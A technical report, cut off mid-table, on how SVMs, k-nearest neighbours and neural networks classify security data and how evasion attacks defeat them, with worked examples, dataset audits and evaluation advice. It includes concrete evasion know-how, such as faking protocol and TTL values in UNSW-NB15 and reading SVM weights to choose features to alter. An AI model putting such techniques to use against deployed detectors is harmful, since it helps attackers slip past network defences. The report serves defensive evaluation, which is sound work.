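# Support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours and neural networks on security data: how they classify and how they are evaded

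## What a security classifier sees, and what it means to evade it

A security classifier sorts network connections, files or messages into malicious and benign, using a rule fitted to labelled examples. It usually works beside an older kind of detector, which compares each input with signatures, the patterns that analysts have taken from known attacks. Signature matching is fast, but small changes to an attack's code defeat it, and it has no signature for an attack that nobody has seen before. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how, for these reasons, designers of spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detection systems (programs that watch a network for signs of attack) added machine learning to catch attacks that signatures missed.

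Security classifiers commonly use a support vector machine, k-nearest neighbours or a neural network. A support vector machine puts its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between the two classes. K-nearest neighbours takes a vote among the k stored examples most similar to the new input, and a neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums. All three are open to evasion, which means altering a malicious input after training so that the classifier labels it benign. Attackers can keep altering an input until it passes, a difficulty that classifiers of flowers or handwriting do not face. How much they must alter it depends on where the boundary lies, which differs considerably among the three methods.

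### From a connection, a file or a message to a row of numbers

Before any of these methods can classify an email or a PDF, a separate program extracts a fixed list of measurements, called features. The classifier receives only the resulting row of numbers, the feature vector x.

The simplest scheme for email gives each dictionary word its own feature, set to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". The feature for "cheap" becomes 0, and the new spelling has no feature until the defender retrains the filter with a larger dictionary.

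A PDF is a hierarchy of objects, and keywords in the file mark what each object is. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) represents each PDF by how often each keyword occurs. The training files yielded about 100 keywords, so each PDF became a row of about 100 counts.

There is more choice in how to describe a network connection. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes each connection by 30 features, including its duration, the number of packets in each direction, packet lengths, the rate in bytes per second and the pauses between packets. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) uses only 16, all yes-or-no entries. Four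 record flags in the packet header, four place the source port in one of four ranges, four do the same for the destination port, and four give the protocol. A TCP packet from port 50,000 to port 80 with only its SYN flag set (the flag that opens a connection) therefore becomes four ones and twelve zeros.

The sixteen entries don't include duration or volume. Two connections with the same ports, protocol and flags therefore get the same vector and the same classification, even if one carries a stolen database. An attacker can change anything the features leave out without affecting the classification, so the choice of features partly determines how attackers can evade the classifier before anyone trains a model.

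### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

This section and later ones use a dataset small enough to check by hand. Each record describes a period of network activity using two features, failed connections (x₁) and outbound volume (x₂), both on a scale from 0 to 10. Three records are benign and three are malicious. A seventh record, (6,6), is also malicious, and an attacker wants to disguise it.

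| Record (x₁, x₂) | True class | Score x₁ + x₂ − 7 |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | benign | −4 |
| (1,1) | benign | −5 |
| (0,2) | benign | −5 |
| (5,5) | malicious | 3 |
| (6,5) | malicious | 4 |
| (7,4) | malicious | 4 |
| (6,6) | malicious, to be disguised | 5 |

The last column comes from a rule made up for illustration, g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 7, which has the same parts as a trained classifier. The rule computes a score g(x) from the feature vector and compares it with a threshold, here zero. In the convention of Biggio and colleagues, a negative score means "benign" and a score of zero or more means "malicious". The points where the answer changes form the decision boundary, which for this rule is the straight line x₁ + x₂ = 7.

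A false positive is a benign record labelled malicious, which wastes an analyst's time or blocks a legitimate user. A false negative is a malicious record labelled benign, which is the error an evading attacker tries to cause. Lowering the alarm threshold makes false negatives less likely but false positives more likely. Suppose the defender lowers it so that any score of −4.5 or above raises an alarm. To get the record (6,6) past the classifier, the attacker must now reduce its two features by a total of more than 9.5 units, up from just over 5. But the benign record (2,1), with its score of −4, now raises an alarm too. On a real network, where benign connections usually far outnumber malicious ones, even a small false positive rate can produce more alarms than analysts can investigate.

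### How far a record has to move

The natural measure of resistance to evasion is the distance from a record to the nearest point with a different answer. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, call it the robustness radius. For a classifier f and a record x,

ρ(f, x) = inf { d(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

where d is a distance and "inf" means the greatest lower bound. The formula needs a lower bound rather than a minimum because a record that lands exactly on the line x₁ + x₂ = 7 has score zero and still counts as malicious. Any step beyond the line changes the answer.

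The definition does not specify which distance to use, and three are common. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the changes to all features. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature. If (6,6) becomes (4,3), the changes are 2 and 3, so the ℓ1 distance is 5, the ℓ2 distance is √13 ≈ 3.61 and the ℓ∞ distance is 3.

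Under the illustrative rule, the record must lose 5 units in total to reach the boundary, so its robustness radius is 5 in ℓ1, however the attacker divides the loss between the features. In ℓ2, the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle at (3.5, 3.5) and has length 5/√2 ≈ 3.54. In ℓ∞, the radius is 2.5. The same record and boundary give three different radii, so a radius means little without the distance used and the scale of the features. Measuring volume in units half as large, for example, would double the numerical size of every change in it.

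Biggio and colleagues hold that the distance measure should reflect the attacker's effort. For keyword counts, this suggests the ℓ1 distance, which is the number of keywords added or removed. A spammer's limit might be the number of words they can change before the message no longer works as an advertisement.

The definition does not require a smooth score. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, a 2019 paper, uses the same radius for nearest-neighbour and tree classifiers, with distance measured in any norm, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The definition does not require the true class either, so the radius can be estimated on unlabelled data, as *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, also from 2019, points out. A classifier that is always wrong, or that gives every input the same answer, can therefore have large radii.

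If an attack changes the classifier's answer by moving an input a distance of 4, the radius is at most 4. A failed attack may mean that the radius is large, or only that the search was poor. Ruling out every attack within distance r requires a proof that no point in that range gets a different answer.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the first formal treatment of the problem, modelled evasion as a game in which the attacker incurs a penalty for every feature changed. It computed the lowest-penalty disguise that would get a message past a naive Bayes spam filter, which adds up the separate evidence of each word. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) rejected the assumption that the attacker knows the whole classifier. It proved that an attacker who only submits inputs and reads the answers can find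 an evasion with a nearly minimal penalty in a manageable number of queries if the classifier is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of the features.

The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues organised such assumptions under the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. One might expect the goal to be a score just below zero. The paper's attacker wants more, because a defender could catch a record that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. This attacker looks for the lowest score within a budget:

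minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ is the original malicious record and d_max the largest change allowed. With an ℓ1 budget of 7, the attacker can bring (6,6) down to a score of −2, and moving the threshold to −1 would no longer catch it. The budget and the robustness radius are two views of one boundary: evasion is possible when the budget exceeds the radius, and impossible when it falls short.

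In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the classifier's answers to inputs the attacker chooses. An attacker who lacks the parameters may still collect similar data, train a surrogate (a stand-in for the target) and attack that. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, defines the current terms: "white-box" means full knowledge of the system, "black-box" means little or none, often with query access, and "gray-box" covers everything in between. These labels do not map exactly onto the older ones. The perfect-knowledge attacker of 2013 knows the trained model but need not have the training data, whereas a white-box attacker in the NIST sense has both. For k-nearest neighbours the difference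 disappears, because the stored training records are the model.

Few real attackers know everything about the classifier, but a defender has good reason to test against one who does. That test gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance, whereas results from a test that assumes the attacker lacks some details hold only until attackers learn them.

Capability is what the attacker can change. In evasion, the attacker can change inputs when the classifier is in use, and usually only some of their features. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues only allowed keyword counts to rise. Under that restriction, (6,6) could never evade the illustrative rule, because raising either feature raises the score. Additions can evade a rule only if raising some feature, at some value, lowers the score. *Adversarial Challenges in Network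 Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) points out a further restriction on traffic features, which is that many depend on one another. A connection's packet rate is its packet count divided by its duration, so an attacker can't change the rate without changing at least one of the other two. A distance computed as if every feature could change freely can therefore make evasion look easier than it is.

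### Evasion and poisoning

A poisoning attack tampers with the training process, usually by planting or altering training records. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks in computer security targeted the automatic generation of worm signatures in 2006 and spam classification in 2008. An evasion attack targets a classifier that has already been trained.

In the six-record example, an attacker evades the classifier by changing (6,6) so that it crosses a fixed boundary. A poisoner might instead add a copy of (6,6), labelled benign, to the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 would then find that copy at distance zero and classify the original record as benign, even though the attacker hasn't changed it. Controlling where training data comes from helps against poisoning but not against evasion, which can succeed even when the training data is clean.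 The rest of this report concerns evasion.

### Why test accuracy does not measure resistance

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on records held out from training. This assumes stationarity, meaning that the data met in use come from the same source as the training data. An evading attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. Test accuracy is an average over unaltered records, and it depends only on which side of the boundary each record lies, not on its distance from the boundary.

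A second made-up rule, g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 9.5, also classifies all seven records correctly, so both rules have 100% accuracy. But under the second rule, (6,6) reaches the boundary after losing a total of only 2.5 units, rather than 5. More test data from the same source would help tell the rules apart only if some of it fell between the two lines, where ordinary records are rare and disguised ones are likely to end up.

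Wang and colleagues propose a measure that reflects the difference. Astuteness is the share of records that a classifier labels correctly and that have a robustness radius of at least r. With r = 2.5 in the ℓ2 distance, the first rule scores five out of six on the labelled records and the second scores three out of six. Every record that fails to meet the criteria under either rule is malicious. However, measuring astuteness requires a proven lower bound on each radius. Without one, an evaluator must use resistance to known attacks instead, which may overstate the classifier's astuteness but cannot understate it.

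Raj and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on network data to 99.98% accuracy. When they shifted the standardised features by at most 0.01, its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, while a convolutional neural network under the same limit kept 95.5%. They conclude that high accuracy and robustness are inversely related, but they tested only three models on one dataset, which is too little evidence for that claim. Their features also included each connection's identifier and timestamp, converted to numbers. A forest can split the values in such columns very finely, so part of the drop may come from columns that don't describe behaviour. The result does show that a ranking of models by accuracy can change under attack.

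Testing a model on unaltered records from unfamiliar networks does not show how well it resists evasion either. Hakim and colleagues tested four small models on traffic from two networks not used in training, and separately ran the same black-box attack against all four. They found no relation between a model's robustness to the attack and how well it carried over to the other networks. Four models and 100 attacked records are thin evidence that no relation exists, and the study measured robustness by the drop in accuracy, which reflects how many answers changed but not how much each record had to be altered.

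*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, a 2026 study of fifteen detection models, notes that evaluations often report detection performance separately from the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors. On its own, a low success rate can mislead as badly as high accuracy. A classifier that already misses most malicious records can still have a low attack success rate, because the attacker only needs to disguise the few it catches, and those may be the obvious ones furthest from the boundary.

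## Preparing the data and measuring detection before any attack

An attack test counts only the malicious records that the classifier detected before anyone altered them, so the defender first needs a trustworthy detection rate, the share of malicious records that raise an alarm. Published rates are often too high. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences and found at least three methodological errors in every one. They found some data snooping in 73% of the papers, meaning that training or tuning used information that nobody would have when the classifier is in use.

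Defenders introduce many such errors when they choose features, encode and scale them, split the records and set the alarm threshold. A mistake at one of these steps can ruin k-nearest neighbours but barely affect a neural network, or the reverse.

### Three traffic datasets and their faults

Organisations rarely publish real traffic because it can expose addresses and message contents. Most public datasets therefore come from laboratory networks, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 datasets. Three are especially common in research on evasion.

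| Dataset | Origin of the traffic | Features | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | simulated US Air Force network, 1998 | 41 (121 after encoding) | 125,973 training, 22,544 test |
| UNSW-NB15 | hardware traffic generator, 2015 | 42 | 175,341 training, 82,332 test |
| CIC-IDS2017 | simulated attacker and victim networks, 2017 | about 80 | over 2.8 million, no official split |

NSL-KDD is the KDD Cup 1999 dataset with redundant records removed. Belavagi, Singh and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Anomaly Based Intrusion Detection Techniques*, report 98.88% accuracy for a neural network on NSL-KDD and 93.76% on UNSW-NB15. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, audited seven widely cited datasets but left out NSL-KDD because researchers have long known that its underlying data is faulty. Many earlier experiments used NSL-KDD, so it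 is still useful for comparison, but a high score on it is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a present-day network.

In UNSW-NB15, Flood and colleagues found that the protocol and the time to live (a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one) are enough to separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy, though neither has any obvious connection with how the attacks work. This flaw in the dataset also distorts comparisons between evasion methods. One published white-box attack on UNSW-NB15 always succeeded against the neural network it was computed on, but its success rate was 79% on other neural networks and 17% on decision trees. Flood and colleagues fooled every model they tried, every time, by switching every attack record to the UDP protocol and giving it time-to-live values typical of benign traffic. Anyone using UNSW-NB15 should therefore also report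 results with those features removed.

The records in CIC-IDS2017 contain errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced many of them to the program that summarises packets into flows, the rows that each describe one connection. The program closed a flow at the first packet with a FIN flag, although a TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent one. The leftover packets became separate flows with the same label as the original, and these fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The labels were based only on addresses and time windows, so a connection between attacker and victim counted as an attack even if the attacker sent no data. One denial-of-service tool was meant to exhaust a server by holding connections open, but it sent the server requests to close them. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic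 when they repaired the dataset.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended this work to the dataset's 2018 successor and released improved versions of both. The improved versions still need cleaning. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, started with 2,099,971 usable flows from the improved 2017 release and removed 384,774, nearly all exact duplicates.

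Correcting a dataset cannot add variety that the original traffic lacked. Flood and colleagues found that all the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 targeted the same web page. In 97% of those flows, the size of the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a value that never occurred in benign traffic. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly by recognising that page.

Papers that use CIC-IDS2017 may not be using the same records. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts that different papers reported for it and found no two alike. The current advice is to use a corrected release, state which one, remove duplicates before splitting the data, and add results from a more recent dataset. One candidate is GeNIS, which is described in *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025). Its creators used a flow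 tool written in response to the faults in the CIC-IDS2017 program.

### Choosing features

Some features, called shortcuts, separate the classes in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the attacks. Engelen and colleagues advise removing flow identifiers, source and destination addresses, source ports and timestamps before training. They leave open whether to keep the destination port, which describes the service under attack.

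Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of such features on 3.6 million flows from a network of connected devices. A single machine sent 99.5% of the malicious flows in six of the seven attack categories combined, and the dataset's creators recorded each category in its own period. Roy and Minu scored each model by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on benign and malicious traffic. When they added timestamps to features describing traffic behaviour, a boosted-tree model's score rose from 92.6% to 99.3%, because the model could learn when the attacks took place. A linear model's score stayed at 90.6% because a single straight boundary cannot isolate several scattered periods.

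A neural network's score fell from 92.6% to 84.1%. Its detection of denial-of-service attacks averaged 72.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points, which fits two runs near 100% and one near 18%. Leaked timestamps therefore made the neural network the least predictable of the models. However, Roy and Minu's linear model was logistic regression, which is closely related to the linear support vector machine, and they did not test k-nearest neighbours.

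K-nearest neighbours is harmed most by features that carry no information. It learns no weights, so every feature adds to the distance, useful or not. In the small dataset of the previous section, the record (6,6) lies 1 unit from its nearest malicious neighbour and 6.4 units from its nearest benign one, (2,1). If a third, meaningless feature is added in which (6,6) differs by 9 from every malicious record but matches (2,1), the nearest malicious record is 9.1 units away, farther than (2,1), which is still 6.4 units away.

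Simple models can learn shortcuts too. DREBIN, a feature set for Android malware, describes each app with many yes-or-no features, including which web addresses appear in its code. Arp and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on these features, using 10,000 benign apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. It detected 96.4% of the malware. When they took the malware from Google's store as well, detection fell to 84.6%. One of the five features that most strongly indicated a benign app was the address play.google.com, so the first classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. Accuracy fell much less than detection, from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were benign.

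Arp and colleagues recommend inspecting the features that most influence a classifier, which is easy for a linear model and harder for k-nearest neighbours and neural networks. But removing suspicious features can make a classifier miss some real attacks. Roy and Minu's dataset included DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through ordinary name lookups. With only behavioural features, all four of their models missed all of these flows.

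### Encoding categories

Protocols and services are categories, and numbering them 1, 2, 3 gives them a meaningless order. One-hot encoding, the usual remedy, gives each possible value its own column, set to 1 if the record has that value and 0 otherwise. NSL-KDD has three categorical features: protocol with 3 values, service with 70 and connection status with 11. These become 84 columns, and adding the 38 numerical features makes 122. Dropping a feature that is zero in every record leaves 121.

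Representing categories as numbers harms a linear support vector machine more than the other two classifiers. It has one weight per column, so its score can only rise or fall steadily as the category number increases. It cannot treat service 30 as suspicious and services 29 and 31 as harmless. A neural network can learn such a pattern, and k-nearest neighbours can still find stored records with the same service number.

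One-hot encoding solves this problem but creates a smaller one for k-nearest neighbours by giving categorical features extra weight. If every column runs from 0 to 1, two records with different services differ by 1 in two columns. This adds 2 to their squared distance, as much as the largest possible differences in two numerical features. Multiplying the one-hot columns by 1/√2 reduces the addition to 1, the most that one numerical feature can add. The list of services should come from the training records alone, with a spare column for any service that first appears later.

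### Scaling

Suppose a new record has 10,350 bytes and a failed-login rate of 0.85, meaning 85% of its login attempts failed. The training data contains one malicious and one benign record.

| Record | Bytes | Failed-login rate | Distance from new record, unscaled | Distance with bytes divided by 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| malicious | 10,000 | 0.90 | 350 | 0.05 |
| benign | 10,400 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.80 |

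Without scaling, the benign record is nearer to the new record than the malicious one is, so a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 misses the attack. The new and malicious records have almost the same failed-login rate, but this feature contributes practically nothing to the distance. Dividing the bytes by 100,000 puts the two features on similar scales and makes the malicious record nearer.

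Poor scaling affects k-nearest neighbours most, because it has no training step that could correct the distances. A support vector machine with the RBF kernel is almost as badly affected, because the kernel measures similarity as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance, with a single γ for all features. With γ = 1 and no scaling, the new record's similarity is exp(−2,500) to the benign record and exp(−122,500) to the malicious one, both effectively zero. A smaller γ would raise both values, but the benign record would still be more similar. After scaling, the similarity is 0.53 to the benign record and 0.997 to the malicious one, which is the correct order. A neural network can compensate by learning a tiny weight for bytes and a large one for failed logins, but features on very different scales make its training slow and unstable.

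Dividing by the largest value in the training data can also go wrong. If one transfer had 10 billion bytes, the byte counts of ordinary connections would all be close to zero, and volume would have little effect on the classification. For his neural networks, Zaro first took logarithms, which turn every tenfold increase in a large value into about the same step. He then standardised each feature using its mean and standard deviation. The choice of scaling also affects the later attack tests, because it sets the units of the robustness radius.

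The scaling constants must come from the training records alone. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes a comparison of six classifiers, including k-nearest neighbours and a support vector machine, on datasets that included NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Preprocessing that used the test records produced higher but unreliable accuracy, and the size of the effect varied by algorithm. Such preprocessing can therefore make a comparison of the three methods favour the wrong one.

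### Splitting the records by time

An attack often produces many nearly identical flows within minutes. If a flood produces 1,000 of them, a random split that keeps 80% for training puts about 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set, so almost every test flow has a close match in the training set. This is likely to raise the test score of k-nearest neighbours with k = 1 the most, because it can classify a test flow by finding that match. The score then measures how well the classifier recognises an attack it has already seen, and is a poor guide to how it would handle the next one.

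Roy and Minu found that random splitting inflated their boosted-tree model's measured detection of attacks by up to 14 percentage points, compared with keeping all flows from the same recording session on one side of the split.

Time order also matters, because traffic changes. Zaro trained models on the earliest 70% of the flows in each class and tested them on the latest 30%. With this split instead of a random one, a random forest's detection of known attacks fell from 100% to 99.5%, and a convolutional neural network's fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. The neural network missed about 1 attack flow in 26, up from fewer than 1 in 1,000.

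*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports a similar pattern on data from electricity networks. A neural network that reads successive measurements had the highest macro-F1 of any model on shuffled data, 0.99, but also the largest drop under stricter evaluation, 0.12. The experiments did not include k-nearest neighbours, which might well lose more because it benefits so much from near-duplicates in the training data.

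A single cut-off date does not suit every dataset. In CIC-IDS2017, different attacks ran on different days, so one cut-off would put whole attack types in the test set only. Zaro avoided this by splitting each attack family separately. His method can still split a session across the cut-off, and keeping sessions whole would make the test stricter.

Splitting the data by time does not prevent every leak. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists several that can remain, such as time windows that overlap the cut-off and scaling constants computed from the whole dataset. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends splitting by time, computing scaling constants from past data only, and also testing on a second dataset. How often to retrain as traffic changes is a separate decision, made after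 choosing the classifier.

### Setting the threshold at a fixed false-positive rate

A threshold of zero is not based on how many false alarms the analysts can handle. The defender should instead choose an acceptable false-positive rate, score benign records kept out of training, and set the threshold so that only that share of them scores above it. Zaro used 20,000 benign validation flows and a rate of 1%, so about 200 flows scored above the threshold. At a rate of 0.01%, only two would, and the threshold would depend largely on which flows happened to be in the sample. Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate therefore requires a very large validation set.

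The validation records must also be separate from the test records. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) classes calibration on the final test data as data snooping, because it uses information the defender would not have before deployment. Even a properly set threshold can produce more false alarms than intended on later traffic. When Zaro set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate on earlier traffic, between 1.4% and 1.6% of later benign flows raised an alarm.

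K-nearest neighbours is the hardest of the three to set to a chosen false-positive rate. With k = 5, the number of malicious neighbours can take only six values, from 0 to 5. Suppose 3% of benign records have at least one malicious neighbour and 0.4% have at least two. The defender can then choose a false-positive rate of 3% or 0.4%, but nothing in between. Giving closer neighbours more weight produces finer scores. Support vector machines and neural networks produce scores that vary continuously, but a neural network's probabilities can round to exactly 1 for many records. In that case, the defender should use the score the network computes before converting it to a probability.

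Classifiers should then be compared at the same false-positive rate. The area under the ROC curve, a common alternative, averages performance over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. Arp and colleagues compared a neural network with a linear support vector machine at finding vulnerable pieces of source code. The areas under the two ROC curves were almost equal, at 0.984 for the neural network and 0.986 for the support vector machine. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, however, the neural network found 81.8% of the vulnerable code and the support vector machine found 96.3%. The support vector machine also had about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

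### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier detects 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It raises 99 true alarms. The other 999,900 flows produce about 5,000 false ones, so only about 2% of alarms are real. This share is the classifier's precision:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of flows that are malicious (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. Better detection hardly helps here, since catching all 100 attacks would add a single true alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

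On a test set in which half the records are malicious, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.5%. Nearly half the training records in NSL-KDD are attacks, so precision measured on a similar sample does not indicate precision on a real network. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the classifier labels 99.5% of the million flows correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would label 99.99% correctly. The defender should therefore report detection at a fixed false-positive rate and calculate precision from the base rate expected on the protected network.

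High overall detection rates can also hide poor detection of new kinds of attack. Zaro removed one attack family at a time from the training data, retrained the models and tested them on the missing family. At a false-positive rate of 1%, all four models had detected at least 99.9% of known attacks when the data was split at random. Average detection of the missing families was 76.2% for a random forest, 40.2% for boosted trees, and 25.8% and 22.8% for the two neural networks. Results varied widely between runs. One of the neural networks detected 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four, although only the random sampling and the starting weights had changed. Zaro recommends reporting detection of held-out families separately and giving the result of every run.

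## Support vector machines: fitting the margin and computing the distance to it

A support vector machine (SVM) trained repeatedly on the same records with the same settings gives practically the same boundary every time, because its training problem has one best answer. The results of Zaro's neural networks, by contrast, varied from one training run to the next. If an SVM's boundary is flat, the defender can compute the exact distance from any record to it with a single division, without running an attack. That distance can be short, and one badly labelled record can make it much shorter. It is harder to judge how easily an SVM with a curved boundary can be evaded, because a common attack fails against some of these SVMs even though they are no harder to evade.

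### What training minimises

A linear SVM gives a record the score

g(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant, the bias. Each training record xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. Training finds the w and b that minimise the soft-margin objective,

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

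The expression after the summation sign is the hinge loss. A malicious record with a score of 1 or more adds nothing to the sum. One with a score of −2 adds 3, and one with a score of 0.4 adds 0.6 because it is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. For benign records the signs reverse, so a score of −1 or less adds nothing.

The term ½‖w‖² determines that distance. Scores of +1 and −1 mark the two edges of a band around the boundary. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) gives the width of this band, the margin, as 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights mean a wider margin. (Biggio and colleagues use "margin" for half this width.) The constant C sets how heavily training penalises violations. A large C narrows the band to get every record onto the right side, while a small C keeps the band wide and leaves some records inside it or beyond it. A hard-margin SVM permits no violations,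 which is possible only if a flat boundary can separate the classes.

This objective is convex, as Biggio and colleagues note, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Since ½‖w‖² curves upwards in every direction, only one w reaches the minimum. Occasionally, a dataset allows a short range of equally good values for the bias b.

The best w is always a weighted sum of training records:

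w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ between 0 and C.

Correctly classified records outside the band have αᵢ = 0 and could be deleted without changing the boundary. The others are the support vectors. Because αᵢ cannot exceed C, C also limits how much any single record can contribute to the weights, which matters when some labels are wrong.

Penalising large weights helps when there are many features and few records, because countless boundaries then fit the training data perfectly and many of them classify new records badly. Biggio and colleagues trained classifiers on only 500 PDF files, each described by about 100 keyword counts, and these classifiers labelled almost all unaltered test files correctly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, trained on 30,000 Android apps with 10,000 yes-or-no features. Their linear SVM detected almost as much malware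 as the best model compared, which caught over 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. These results show that SVMs do well under such conditions, but all the models compared were SVM variants, so the results don't show that another method would have done worse.

### The linear boundary on six records

Training on the six records of the small dataset gives w = (0.24, 0.32) and b = −1.8. The benign record (2,1) scores exactly −1 and the malicious record (5,5) exactly +1, so these two are the support vectors. Each has α = 0.08, and 0.08 × (5,5) − 0.08 × (2,1) = (0.24, 0.32), which is w. Any C of at least 0.08 produces this boundary. The length of w is 0.4, so the margin is 2/0.4 = 5, which is also the distance between the two support vectors. The other four records could move anywhere outside the band without changing w or b.

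The record that the attacker wants to disguise, (6,6), scores 0.24 × 6 + 0.32 × 6 − 1.8 = 1.56. To evade the classifier, the attacker must bring this score below zero. How far the record has to move depends on the distance measure:

| Distance | Divide 1.56 by | Robustness radius | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | the largest weight, 0.32 | 4.875 | (6, 1.125) |
| ℓ2 | the length of w, 0.4 | 3.9 | (3.66, 2.88) |
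| ℓ∞ | the sum of the weights, 0.56 | 2.79 | (3.21, 3.21) |

To minimise the ℓ1 distance, the attacker changes only outbound volume, because its larger weight means each unit of change lowers the score more. The ℓ2 distance is smallest when the changes are proportional to the weights, which moves the record straight towards the boundary. Under ℓ∞, changing a second feature by the same amount adds nothing to the distance, so the attacker lowers both equally. Changing only the number of failed connections would not work, since it starts at 6 and would have to fall by 6.5. If any weights are negative, the divisors use their absolute values.

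Because these radii are exact, the defender can also compute the exact astuteness of a linear SVM, which is the share of records it classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. All six training records lie at least 2.5 from this boundary in ℓ2, so the astuteness at r = 2.5 is six out of six, compared with five and three for the made-up rules of the first section. Maximising the margin gives the hard-margin SVM the largest possible minimum distance between its boundary and the training records, but this does not guarantee any distance for new records.

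A threshold chosen for a fixed false-positive rate changes these radii. If only scores above 0.5 raise an alarm, a drop of 1.06 in the score of (6,6) is enough to evade detection, and the point's ℓ2 radius falls from 3.9 to 2.65. The defender should therefore set the threshold before measuring distances.

### Why the same changes work for every malicious record

The gradient of a score is the list of its rates of change with respect to each feature. For a linear SVM, the gradient is w at every point. The most effective feature to change is therefore the same for every malicious record, unless that feature has already reached its limit. In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, the attack raised the count of one keyword to its maximum before moving to the next keyword.

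With yes-or-no features, the attacker sorts the features by the size of their weights and works down the list, removing those that count against the record and adding absent ones that count in its favour, as far as the attacker's capability allows. Demontis and colleagues calculated the probability that such an attack would alter each Android feature, averaged over all budgets. For the ordinary linear SVM, the probability was between 60% and 90% for each of the five features altered most often. Each of the five was present in at most 3.5% of malware samples, so nearly every malicious app could add it.

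Analysts can read the weights to find shortcuts in the data, but attackers who obtain the weights, or estimate them from a surrogate model, can also read them to learn which features to change.

### One stray record and the choice of C

Suppose a benign record at (6,8) joins the training data. It could be a legitimate backup with many failed connections, or an attack with the wrong label. A straight line can still separate the classes, but it must pass between (6,8) and (5,5). The hard-margin solution becomes w = (2.8, −1.6) and b = −5, with a margin of 0.62. The score of (6,6) rises from 1.56 to 2.2, but its ℓ2 radius falls from 3.9 to 2.2/3.22 = 0.68 because the length of w has risen to 3.22. Raw scores from two SVMs can be compared as measures of safety only after dividing each by the length of its own w.

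The weight on outbound volume has also become negative, so more volume now makes a record look more benign. An attacker who can only raise features could not disguise (6,6) against the earlier boundary, but can now do so by raising volume from 6 to just over 7.375.

A smaller C should reduce the influence of the stray record, but a moderate reduction makes matters worse:

| C | w | b | Margin | ℓ2 radius of (6,6) | Training records on the wrong side |
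|---|---|---|---|---|---|
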